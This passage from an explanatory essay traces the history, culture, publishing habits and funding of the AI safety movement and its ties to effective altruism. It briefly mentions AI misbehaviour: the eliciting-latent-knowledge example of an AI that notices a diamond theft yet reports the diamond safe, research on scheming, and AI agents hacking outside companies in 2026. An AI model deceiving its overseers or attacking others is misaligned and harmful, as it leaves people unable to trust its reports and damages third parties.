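However, Holden Karnofsky, who would direct the most money, began as a sceptic. He had co-founded GiveWell and would later run Open Philanthropy. In May 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong and declined to recommend it to donors. He objected, among other things, that engineers could build a powerful AI as a tool that answers questions, with no goals to pursue in the world. By 2016 he had made AI risk a priority for Open Philanthropy, and that September he included AI in an essay called *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*.

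Much of the change in between came from outside the movement. Stephen Hawking, Russell and two other scientists warned in *The Independent* in May 2014 that creating AI might be the last big event in human history. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared that summer, and Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Deep learning, the method behind today's systems, was beating older techniques at recognising images and speech. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind that January, whose co-founder Shane Legg had told a LessWrong interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

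### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute brought these groups together at a conference in San Juan in January 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others had founded the institute the year before. The guests included Ord, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and an Open Philanthropy employee, as well as Musk, the founders of DeepMind, and academics with no role in the movement, such as the machine-learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Richard Sutton. Nate Soares of MIRI later called the conference a turning point.

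The conference produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who has long dismissed fears of extinction. The signatories could agree because the letter doesn't mention extinction, and the attached list of research topics also covers jobs, law and ordinary software errors. The conference made the subject respectable, partly by describing it in terms that sceptics could accept.

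Musk then pledged $10 million for research, and the institute divided the first part of it among 37 teams that summer. Open Philanthropy added a smaller sum. Most of the money for the field's first large grant programme therefore came from a man who doesn't meet the definition of an insider. That counts against the idea that only effective altruists would have paid for this research. The argument is weaker for the years that followed, when Open Philanthropy went on to fund Russell's centre, OpenAI and a policy institute at Georgetown University, while Musk put his money into OpenAI and later into his own AI company.

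### Did the movement bait and switch?

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, gives the best-documented account of the movement's motives in two papers from April 2023, which are part of a larger study. She distinguishes a public-facing effective altruism, focused on poverty, from a core version focused on existential risk and AI. She argues that the core version existed from the start and that the founders used the public one to win trust and recruits.

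She spent four years reading what effective altruists write online, without joining in, and collected more than 12,000 texts. Her argument draws on 4,836 of them, including 849 from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia. She read them for recurring themes, used web archives to recover deleted or altered pages, and traced grants between organisations. She chose not to interview members because the Centre for Effective Altruism coaches people before they speak to journalists, and she expected members to be more candid with each other.

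Gleiberman's central idea is that phrases such as "doing good" have one meaning for newcomers and another for committed members. A newcomer who hears that all people matter equally thinks of the distant poor, while a committed member thinks of people not yet born. "The most effective charities" means suppliers of malaria nets to the newcomer and AI safety institutes to the member. The movement's organisers described outreach as a funnel, with a wide top for anyone interested in charity and a narrow bottom for people who make the cause their career. Gleiberman argues that each step seems to follow from the last because the words stay the same at every stage.

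Some of the quotations are damning. In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym, advised the group that became 80,000 Hours to speak in public about saving lives and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", meaning existential risk. Scott Alexander, a popular rationalist blogger who supported AI risk charities, wrote in 2015 that supporters should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Jan Kulveit, who joined the movement in 2016 and later ran summer programmes for gifted teenagers, agreed with the focus on the far future but disliked how he had been introduced to it. He said that, with some exaggeration, the arrangement resembled "a conspiracy or a church".

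Effective altruists reply that their movement is a question about how to help most, and that its causes changed as members found better answers. *Disagreeing about what's effective isn't disagreeing with effective altruism* argues that someone who rejects a particular conclusion usually disagrees with some effective altruists, not with the project. The writer Freddie deBoer, however, calls effective altruism "a shell game" in a passage that *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games* responds to. He argues that nobody could object to the movement's stated goal, so the goal doesn't explain what the movement is for.

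There is good evidence that many members changed their minds. Karnofsky did so in public, and his earlier doubts are still online. The movement's 2017 survey found that newcomers typically put poverty first and moved to other causes later. That fits honest persuasion and a funnel equally well, but one member quoted by Gleiberman took several years to accept longtermism and "never felt duped or bait-and-switched".

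The movement's interest in AI was also visible in public sources by 2015. MacAskill wrote on an open forum in 2012 that new members tend to start with poverty or animals and are often convinced later by the case for existential risk. Singer's 2015 book on the movement has a chapter on extinction that discusses MIRI. In August 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews reported in *Vox* that talk of existential risk had dominated the movement's conference at Google, and that this worried him. Someone who had only watched a talk about malaria nets would not have known about this interest, but anyone who followed the movement could have.

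The documents show that several founders cared about existential risk from the beginning, and that influential people recommended presenting poverty first because it was easier to sell. They don't show that the founders saw poverty only as a way to draw people in. The bluntest statement of that view in the paper comes from Yudkowsky, who had co-founded MIRI rather than an effective altruist charity. He wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only for bringing people to "the actual plot". Ord and MacAskill say nothing of the kind in the passages that Gleiberman quotes. The quotations show that some people held this attitude, but not how common it was. The pseudonymous leader of 2011 guessed that only 10 to 15% of Giving What We Can's ordinary members were heavily interested in existential risk.

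The stronger version is also hard to reconcile with how much the movement has given away. The $1.4 billion that Singer says its donors have sent to effective charities would be an extraordinary amount to spend on recruitment. Gleiberman answers that members now value such giving largely for the credibility it brings, and she quotes people saying so from 2017 onwards. But those people were already convinced about existential risk, so their statements are little evidence of why everyone else gives. Gleiberman doesn't doubt that effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing good.

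When MacAskill promoted *What We Owe the Future* in 2022, he said that the idea of helping unknown future people had at first left him cold. That may be true, but his account omits that he had been listing existential risk among the movement's causes since at least 2010. A reader of the 2022 interviews would think the movement had only recently taken up a subject its founders had discussed for over a decade.

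Gleiberman's second paper goes further and calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". *Transhumanism* (Farman 2022) describes a movement often associated with technologies that would redefine the human body, though its core argument is about the mind. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both transhumanists, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk reflects this. If never reaching humanity's full potential counts as a catastrophe, a safe world that never builds superintelligence is also a catastrophe, and Bostrom has said that never developing it would be "a huge tragedy". But the argument that AI might kill everyone doesn't depend on that part of the definition, and Wiener made his version of it without any wish to upload minds or settle galaxies.

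According to Gleiberman, the AI agenda came before effective altruism, and the movement developed partly to serve it. This is a problem for critics who cite her to show that effective altruists invented the fear of AI.

### An old idea and a new field

Gleiberman's appendix lists organisations linked to effective altruism and the year each began. Of those she associates with AI safety, only MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute date from before 2011. Around fifty date from 2012 to 2022, more than a third of them from 2022 alone. She counts loosely, including OpenAI and Anthropic as well as student groups, and by design she omits organisations with no link to the movement. Even so, a few doubtful entries could not explain the growth from two to around fifty.

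Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, because AI improved dramatically in those ten years. Musk's gift and the interest at DeepMind suggest this. But someone still had to pay for doctorates and persuade physics students to change subject. The AI researchers who met in 2009 knew of Good's argument and mostly set it aside, and for several years afterwards nearly everyone working on the problem full-time was at the two institutes that transhumanists had started.

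The claim that effective altruism brought the debate forward by some years therefore has much better support than the claim that it started the debate. Without the movement, people alarmed by ChatGPT in late 2022 could still have read the main arguments in Wiener, Good and Bostrom, but they would probably have found far fewer researchers working on the problem and fewer organisations proposing remedies.

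## How does the community produce and spread its ideas?

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, *First Monday*, April 2024) is the main sociological study of how staff at the fifty or so organisations founded after 2011 got their ideas about AI. It bears mostly on the direction claim, because whoever writes the reading list, runs the job board and sets the prize questions has some means of steering a debate.

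### The study and its central idea

Ahmed and colleagues asked how people in AI safety build and maintain a community through their social, intellectual and organisational habits. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), a podcast discussion, Ahmed told Hendrix that the project began in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money was going to a tight-knit group she had been running into since graduate school at Berkeley. The researchers started with the people and projects that his FTX Future Fund paid for. Some recipients were computer science professors who used the money to take a semester off teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant. The researchers also studied 80,000 Hours and the community's web forums.

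The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina popularized the term "epistemic culture" in a 1999 book comparing how particle physicists and molecular biologists decide that they know something. Ahmed and colleagues apply the term to AI safety. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, a network with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. In their view, the community's moral convictions and factual claims have fused. A newcomer might learn from the same people that AI could end humanity and that anyone with the right skills ought to work on preventing it.

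The study looks for this culture in four places: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

### How a student meets the ideas

The study opens with an imaginary computer science undergraduate who worries about the ethics of the technology. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds forums where people debate AI and the future of humanity, and decides to make AI risk her career. She then takes a job at a company that builds large language models and, in her spare time, reads forum papers on how to make them safer.

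Nobody directs a newcomer, but people in the same network have prepared each step she takes. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed describes a small canon that newcomers read, including Ord's *The Precipice*, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Bostrom's book. The 80,000 Hours job board sorts vacancies by cause, and its AI listings have included posts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government.

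*Building the field of AI safety*, a career guide, says that only a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025. It credits much of this growth to deliberate recruitment and training, and argues that an hour spent on recruiting can lead to many hours of research. But the guide aims to persuade readers to become recruiters, and the release of ChatGPT during those years may also explain some of the growth. A LessWrong post, *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, mocks the reasoning as the "EA pyramid scheme argument". By this reasoning, someone who recruits two people like herself has doubled her impact, but if everyone followed it, nobody would do the research.

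Some insiders also worry about what recruits learn. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people in reading groups may skim the texts and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. If this is common, the number of people who worry about AI existential risk is little evidence of how good the arguments are. The post doesn't measure how common it is.

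Students can now enter AI safety without first getting involved in effective altruism. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to pick an open problem "whose language already feels like home" and start proving results. It directs beginners to MATS and SPAR, two programmes that pair them with mentors, and its list of funders includes both the UK government's AI institute and Coefficient Giving. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. This supports Olvera's view that AI safety is becoming a movement of its own. But Transformer also says that a close-knit group of EA-aligned donors funds MATS, so recruits with no interest in effective altruism may still learn the field from people whom EA-aligned donors chose to support.

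### How a forecast becomes a cited number

Forecasting has long been part of the field. Someone writes a question precise enough to settle later, such as when an AI system will pass a certain set of tests. Visitors to a site such as Metaculus enter estimates, and the site combines them into a single figure, usually a median, which anyone can then quote as the forecast. Metaculus' *AI Safety* page alone collects 48 such questions.

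*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews published by the research nonprofit FAR AI, cites median forecasts for human-level AI of 2031 from 154 people on Metaculus and 2032 from 313 people on Manifold, a betting site. A writer in a hurry would probably leave out the number of people, and "forecasters expect human-level AI by 2031" sounds more authoritative than the guesses of 154 volunteers. The same passage cites a survey of 1,714 people whose median was 2047. A journalist's choice of figure can therefore shift the reported date by up to 16 years, although the sources asked somewhat different questions.

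The volunteers could still be right. People who follow AI closely for fun may well forecast it better than researchers who are busy with their own projects, but the only way to tell is to check their track record.

Hendrix says that Senator Chuck Schumer asked each guest at one of his AI forums in Congress for their "p(doom)", the rationalist community's slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The term had reached the Senate but was still ambiguous. One guest might have meant extinction by 2040, and another a permanent loss of human control at any time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, had warned that even accurate forecasts are of no use if decision-makers misinterpret them.

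The community also pays people to forecast. The EA Forum's *Metaculus* page lists a contest with a $2,500 prize pool run with Future Perfect, a section of the news site *Vox*. Another, with $25,000 in prizes, was run with the investment firm Bridgewater, which shows that forecasting also appeals to people who aren't worried about extinction.

### How a forum post becomes a reference

Someone with an idea about AI risk can post it on LessWrong without going through an editor or referee, and get detailed criticism the same day. Readers vote on the post, and others write posts that build on it. A scholar who later needs a definition may find the clearest one on the forum.

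In 2022 a post on the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, described three ways to frame the difference between outer and inner misalignment. Roughly, outer misalignment means giving an AI the wrong goal, and inner misalignment means giving it the right goal but the AI learning a different one. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) cites the post, along with a well-known paper on language models that Gebru co-wrote. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, also cites a LessWrong guide to the communities around AI safety. Later scholars can cite these papers instead of the posts, and their readers may never learn that the ideas came from a forum.

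Scholars in every field sometimes cite web pages, and a citation isn't an endorsement. Ahmed is concerned that people on the forums feel such urgency that they build on each other's unreviewed work very quickly. A mistake in an early post can end up in many later ones.

### How a prize steers a topic

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a contest to find a way of training an AI to report what it knows, a problem it called "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and the diamond's owner checks on it through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI may have noticed the theft, but if its training rewarded answers that looked right to the owner, it might still report that the diamond is safe.

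The contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 and $100,000 prizes for a solution. The centre had defined the problem itself and paid an average of less than $1,400 per proposal, partly because entrants who didn't win a prize received nothing. When FAR AI's interviewer later asked experts which research they would recommend, eliciting latent knowledge was among their answers. They might have recommended it without the contest, since the problem is real.

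Prizes are also an old method. In 1714 the British government offered one for a way of finding longitude at sea, and a clockmaker without academic standing solved the problem. Contests can let outsiders in because judges assess entries more than credentials. This counts a little against the exclusion claim, though the sponsor still decides which problem entrants work on.

### What the study can't show

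Knorr Cetina compared two sciences, whereas Ahmed and colleagues describe one community and say they don't explore parallel ones in depth. They show that these habits exist and reinforce one another. Without a comparison group, they can't show that the habits are unusual or make people's beliefs less accurate. Economists also have a canon, for example, and medical charities also fund the research they want. Ahmed told Overthink that Gleiberman compares effective altruism with the Federalist Society, the American network of conservative lawyers. A systematic comparison of the two would reveal more about what is peculiar to AI safety.

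The study can't measure influence either. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) saw signs of the community's political influence in a Senate group's plan for AI policy but considered the size of its impact unclear.

The study also appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. Jacob Metcalf, one of the editors, told Hendrix he had wanted "a supportive peer review process". Several of the papers had struggled to find a publisher, and earlier reviewers had called some of them too negative or too sweeping. Metcalf thinks these reviewers were reluctant to let anyone criticise their field. He may be right, but AI safety researchers could give much the same reason for avoiding academic journals. The study's description could still be accurate, and anyone can check it against the job boards and forums.

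Ahmed's complaint about disclosure is more serious. She told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users suggest not mentioning that a project was related to EA. If people hide such ties, readers can't allow for them as they do when they know a tobacco company paid for a study.

### A field outside the university

Transformer gives the fullest account of why so much of this work takes place outside universities. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so its criticism comes from within the movement's own funding network. Until recently, most academics considered alignment "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. American government agencies showed little interest in funding it, and no university could afford the computing power to train the largest models. Researchers went to companies and nonprofits instead, and published their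 work on forums or as preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

Some of the separation was also by choice. Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. The first answer is the most worrying, because people outside the group are more likely to notice mistakes its members share.

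Transformer describes one drawback of this. Researchers who study language complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside an AI model, keep reinventing existing methods. Another possible drawback is wishful interpretation. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. According to the paper, a small, tight-knit set of overlapping authors who already expected powerful AI soon wrote most of the papers claiming to find such behaviour. Its authors take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it. Some evidence, however, such as the hacking of outside companies by AI agents in 2026, does not depend on these researchers or their expectations.

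### Are forums worse than journals?

Defenders say that the forums are open to anyone and produce criticism faster than journals do. They are right about the speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science has also deteriorated so much that some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews.

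The claim about openness is only partly true. Anyone can join LessWrong, but people who want to join the Alignment Forum must first win "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough. Being open to outsiders also doesn't help much if they stay away. Krueger wrote on LessWrong that some of the site's claims lead established researchers to think its users are very confident and know very little.

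The forums publish harsh criticism of the community. Karnofsky attacked the Singularity Institute in a 2012 LessWrong post. A more recent post, *What just happened?*, argues that alignment research is no longer "robustly good for the world" under any widely accepted definition.

There was also plenty of disagreement among the 17 AI safety experts FAR AI interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. Nine thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Alex Turner, for example, said Bostrom was simply wrong about how reinforcement learning (training by reward) affects an AI's goals. Concern about safety had played a part in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, but five of the experts thought founding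 them was probably bad.

The interviews show that insiders argue about how a catastrophe might happen and what to do about it, so the community isn't a sect. But eight of the 17 interviewees called the field too insular, and four said that its members defer too much to a few leading thinkers. The interviewer notes that nobody from MIRI was available and that everyone invited already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The interviews therefore can't show whether someone who doubted the whole idea would have got a hearing.

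Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that even ordinary academic standards would be too low for this field. Most AI researchers report a system's average performance to show what it can do, whereas alignment researchers have to show what it will never do, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave. Passing 99.9% of tests would impress most AI researchers, but alignment researchers should care most about the 0.1% that the system fails. Navaie proposes eight principles for such research, including independent verification of results.

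Navaie checked ten alignment papers to see how far current work falls short. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. With a sample of ten, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The test is also harsh on papers with new results, which nobody has had time to replicate. Navaie didn't apply the same test to papers from the rest of AI research, so the pilot can't show that alignment researchers check each other's work less than other AI researchers do.

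### How other young fields compare

Machine-learning researchers of every kind, not just those in AI safety, now post their papers online before peer review. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) surveys 50 papers on the security of AI agents, nearly all from 2024 or later. Of these, 37 were preprints and only ten had appeared at peer-reviewed venues. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts.

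It is also not unusual for a field to grow up around a donor. Ahmed points to a history by Chris Wiggins and Matt Jones, in which the mathematician John McCarthy said he coined the term "artificial intelligence" when he wanted money from the Rockefeller Foundation. AI ethics researchers, like AI safety researchers, write mostly with people in their own field. One reader who replied to Transformer doubted that a fair comparison would show academia to be less insular.

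The community is more distinctive in two ways. First, it recommends the field to people on the basis of a general theory of how to do good. Agent security also has preprints and prizes, but no careers charity ranks it against malaria as a problem to work on. Second, work and private life overlap closely. Transformer describes funders, researchers and company staff in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who share offices, friends and sometimes partners. Academics also form relationships with colleagues, but they less often depend on the same few donors as everyone they know.

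### What has reached peer review

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) reported that AI safety had no conference of its own, only workshops and panels at larger AI conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers at ten peer-reviewed venues between 2020 and 2025, 97% of them at conferences on machine learning or language processing. Another of Transformer's readers says that most MATS scholars now publish at a main conference. The claim that the field avoids peer review is therefore out of date for much of its technical work.

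The count doesn't show what share of all safety research goes through peer review, because nobody has counted the rest. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, leaves out preprints and forum posts, though it acknowledges that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are central to some communities. Many of the 2,182 papers may also come from researchers with no tie to effective altruism. In that case, research on the subject has spread beyond the community, which weakens the direction claim.

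Interpretability accounts for 35% of these papers, attempts to make models misbehave for 19% and alignment training for 18%. *Whose Safety?* finds that the catastrophic risks the field uses to make its public case are almost absent from them. Reviewers at these conferences have checked hundreds of methods for inspecting and controlling AI models but have rarely had to judge the argument that AI could kill everyone or take control.

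This is partly because machine-learning conferences favour experiments, and nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. Philosophy and policy journals would suit the argument better, but they aren't among the ten venues. Still, the extinction argument that policymakers and journalists hear is the part of the field's work that its peer-reviewed conferences have examined least.

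## Who pays for work on AI existential risk?

Coefficient Giving provides more money for work on AI existential risk than all other charitable donors combined. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

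### What Coefficient counts

These totals cover technical AI safety, security and field-building. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million for technical work in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, or 27% and 45% of the totals. The rest presumably paid for security work and field-building, such as courses and fellowships.

The headline totals may not include policy grants. Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, a guide for applicants, lists AI governance and policy among the areas Coefficient's AI fund supports, but the headline totals don't mention them. The relevant grants that Coefficient has published for 2025 add up to roughly $400 million, so the headline figure may leave out about $50 million. That gap matters because many critics object to the policy work more than to the research.

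The totals also include money promised over several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three years. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving.

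Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, and more than $200 million of that came from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna.

### FTX and the other funds

In 2022 Bankman-Fried briefly became a rival to them. His FTX Future Fund opened that February with the goal of giving away $100 million to $1 billion within the year, on AI, pandemics and other longtermist causes. By September it had committed about $160 million. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund's staff resigned, and many recipients never got the rest of their grants. Bankman-Fried stole $10 billion from customers and investors, according to Techdirt. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, cite the scandal as an example of what can happen to a field that depends on a few wealthy donors.

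Several smaller funds still pay for this work. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, gave about $35 million, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, gave about $10 million. Three smaller funds gave perhaps $19 million in total.

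In total, donors other than Coefficient gave about $154 million. Coefficient gave $351 million, or about 70% of the $505 million in outside funding in 2025.

This is a rough figure, because several of the amounts are guesses. Some money may be counted twice, since these funds sometimes give to one another. The total also leaves out private gifts and anything the Future of Life Institute spends from its own reserves. Coefficient's share would fall to 58% if those omissions come to $100 million, and rise to 72% if Coefficient gave $400 million. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* gives an earlier estimate of about 60%, but the page is largely machine-written and so a weak source.

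Coefficient's share may already be falling. Longview is on course to direct about $350 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may spend about $250 million on what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. If these forecasts are right, Coefficient will provide about 56% of the total even though its giving has nearly tripled.

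### Half a billion dollars or more than a billion

Weiss-Blatt, whose research Sacks relied on, estimated in 2023 that effective altruists had put half a billion dollars into AI existential risk. This is plausible because Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants to the field at $330 million by 2023, which would be about two-thirds of Weiss-Blatt's total.

The later figure of over $1 billion is less useful because it adds unspent money to other funders' grants. In a post saved on *Test Information Space*, a page of bookmarks, Weiss-Blatt explains that two earlier totals, of $500 million and $883 million, left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Including it raises them to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, whom Fortune (2025) names among the donors on Weiss-Blatt's map, gave the institute this money in cryptocurrency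 in 2021. The institute kept much of it as an endowment, and money that had not been spent could not have influenced anyone.

### The Anthropic fortune

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could make all of these sums look small. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. That is about 14 times what Coefficient has given to all causes since 2014. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at its $1.5 trillion valuation, into a public benefit fund. Many of its 5,300 employees may also donate, though they can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

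Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings will create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion. Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, is sceptical, pointing out in Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* that the very rich usually give away about 1.2% of their assets a year.

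Applying the two rates to the $112 billion pledge gives $11.2 billion and $1.3 billion a year. Even the lower amount would be more than double what the funders listed above gave to AI safety in 2025. But nobody knows how much of the pledge will go to AI. Charities for poor households and wild animals hope for a share, and the US Treasury secretary has said that at least one founder will donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

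### Money from outside the movement

AI companies also pay for safety research, but they rarely publish what they spend. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on superintelligence, and dissolved the team less than a year later. The 70% estimate excludes what companies spend on their own staff, so Coefficient's share of all spending on safety work must be smaller, by an unknown amount.

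Foundations without ties to EA have mostly funded work on other AI problems. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and Packard, announced a joint programme called Humanity AI, which will spend $500 million over five years on subjects such as democracy, education and work. That averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. Longterm Wiki describes MacArthur's giving to AI safety as minimal.

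Funders outside effective altruism sometimes pay for this work too. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists to work on reducing AI's risks. The two grants together come to about 0.3% of what Coefficient gave Resolution.

Governments have become important funders more recently. In 2023, Britain gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that such institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

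Private donors who worry about catastrophe outspend those who worry about discrimination and jobs by a wide margin. These comparisons don't show that researchers on present harms are short of money overall, because many of them hold ordinary university posts in law, sociology or computer science, which aren't counted in charitable totals.

In electoral politics, the largest sums came from opponents of strict AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee on that side, launched in August 2025 with over $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both figures predate the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections, so the final totals are probably higher. Meta also spent about $24 million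 on federal lobbying in 2024, though that covers every subject it lobbied on. American law bars charitable foundations from funding election campaigns, so foundations that give grants to researchers can't counter this spending directly.

### Does global health still get more?

The simplest test of Robinson's claim in eNCA that global health gets "much more money than AI" is to compare Coefficient's AI commitments with the grants of GiveWell, the largest channel for the movement's giving to global health. GiveWell directed $397 million in 2024. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) puts GiveWell's grants for 2025 at $418 million and projects that they will approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026.

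| Year | Coefficient Giving, AI | GiveWell | GiveWell's total divided by AI total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $397 million | 2.4 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $418 million | 1.2 |
| 2026, expected | over $1 billion | about $1 billion | about 1 |

Robinson is right about the past. Coefficient gave roughly $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations over the decade before 2026, about three times what it had given to AI by 2023. But the gap had nearly closed by 2025, and counting the other AI funders as well as Coefficient would put AI ahead, at $505 million.

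That reversal isn't conclusive, because GiveWell isn't the only source of money for global health. Coefficient Giving makes its own grants for vaccines and other health research, and the effective-giving and careers groups it supports moved about $300 million in 2025, some of it probably to the same charities as GiveWell. But many GiveWell donors have no connection to effective altruism. Global health may therefore still have received more in 2025, but no longer "much more".

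It may soon fall behind. Most of GiveWell's growth in 2026 comes from a single pledge, which Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". Coefficient raised the pledge from $175 million to $1 billion mainly because it expects donors to have more money in future, and much of that money depends on the value of assets it calls extremely volatile. A secondary reason was its growing belief that AI may soon transform the world. It thinks that if AI goes well, the world could become so rich that poor countries need less aid later.

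### Who can afford to do the work

Donors have most influence over who can study AI risk full-time. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to what became MATS, then a side project by people connected to a Stanford student group. The first cohort had five fellows and was run without permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, with around 100 scholars, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Many would have found other careers without the programme, although others were probably determined to enter the field anyway.

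Salaries in this field are a small expense for a billionaire. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an appeal for a fund that makes small grants to individuals, estimates that $1 million pays for about ten person-years of work. At that rate, $100 million would employ 1,000 people for a year, close to the number who worked in the whole field in 2025. Coefficient's budget employs somewhat fewer people per dollar, since some of its grants also pay for computing power and for salaries that compete with those at AI companies.

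The same donors pay for people who take the ideas into policy and journalism. They fund policy fellows in Washington, where a critic told POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that the money was "overwhelmingly lopsided". Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that they also fund journalists.

### Which topics pay

Donors can also change what researchers study. In early 2025 Coefficient published a detailed call for proposals on research directions it considered important. The call helped to more than triple its technical grants that year, to $157 million across more than 200 grants. Young researchers therefore had a financial reason to choose one of the listed directions over an unlisted idea of their own.

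Coefficient timed its call as it did because more capable AI models had made safety experiments more practical. Some researchers would therefore have moved to these topics without the money. Comparing successful applicants' work before and after the call would help to separate the effect of the funding from that of the better models.

Coefficient now also creates organisations that it thinks should exist. It approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first discussing the idea with the institute's founder, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. Two employees can therefore decide whether a line of research gets money from Coefficient, which provides most of the funding in the field.

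In his letter, Berger warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats the people it funds almost like subcontractors. Campos and Schiff think Open Philanthropy's money had already allowed it to express its strategic preferences and ideology across the field by 2023.

### Criticising a donor

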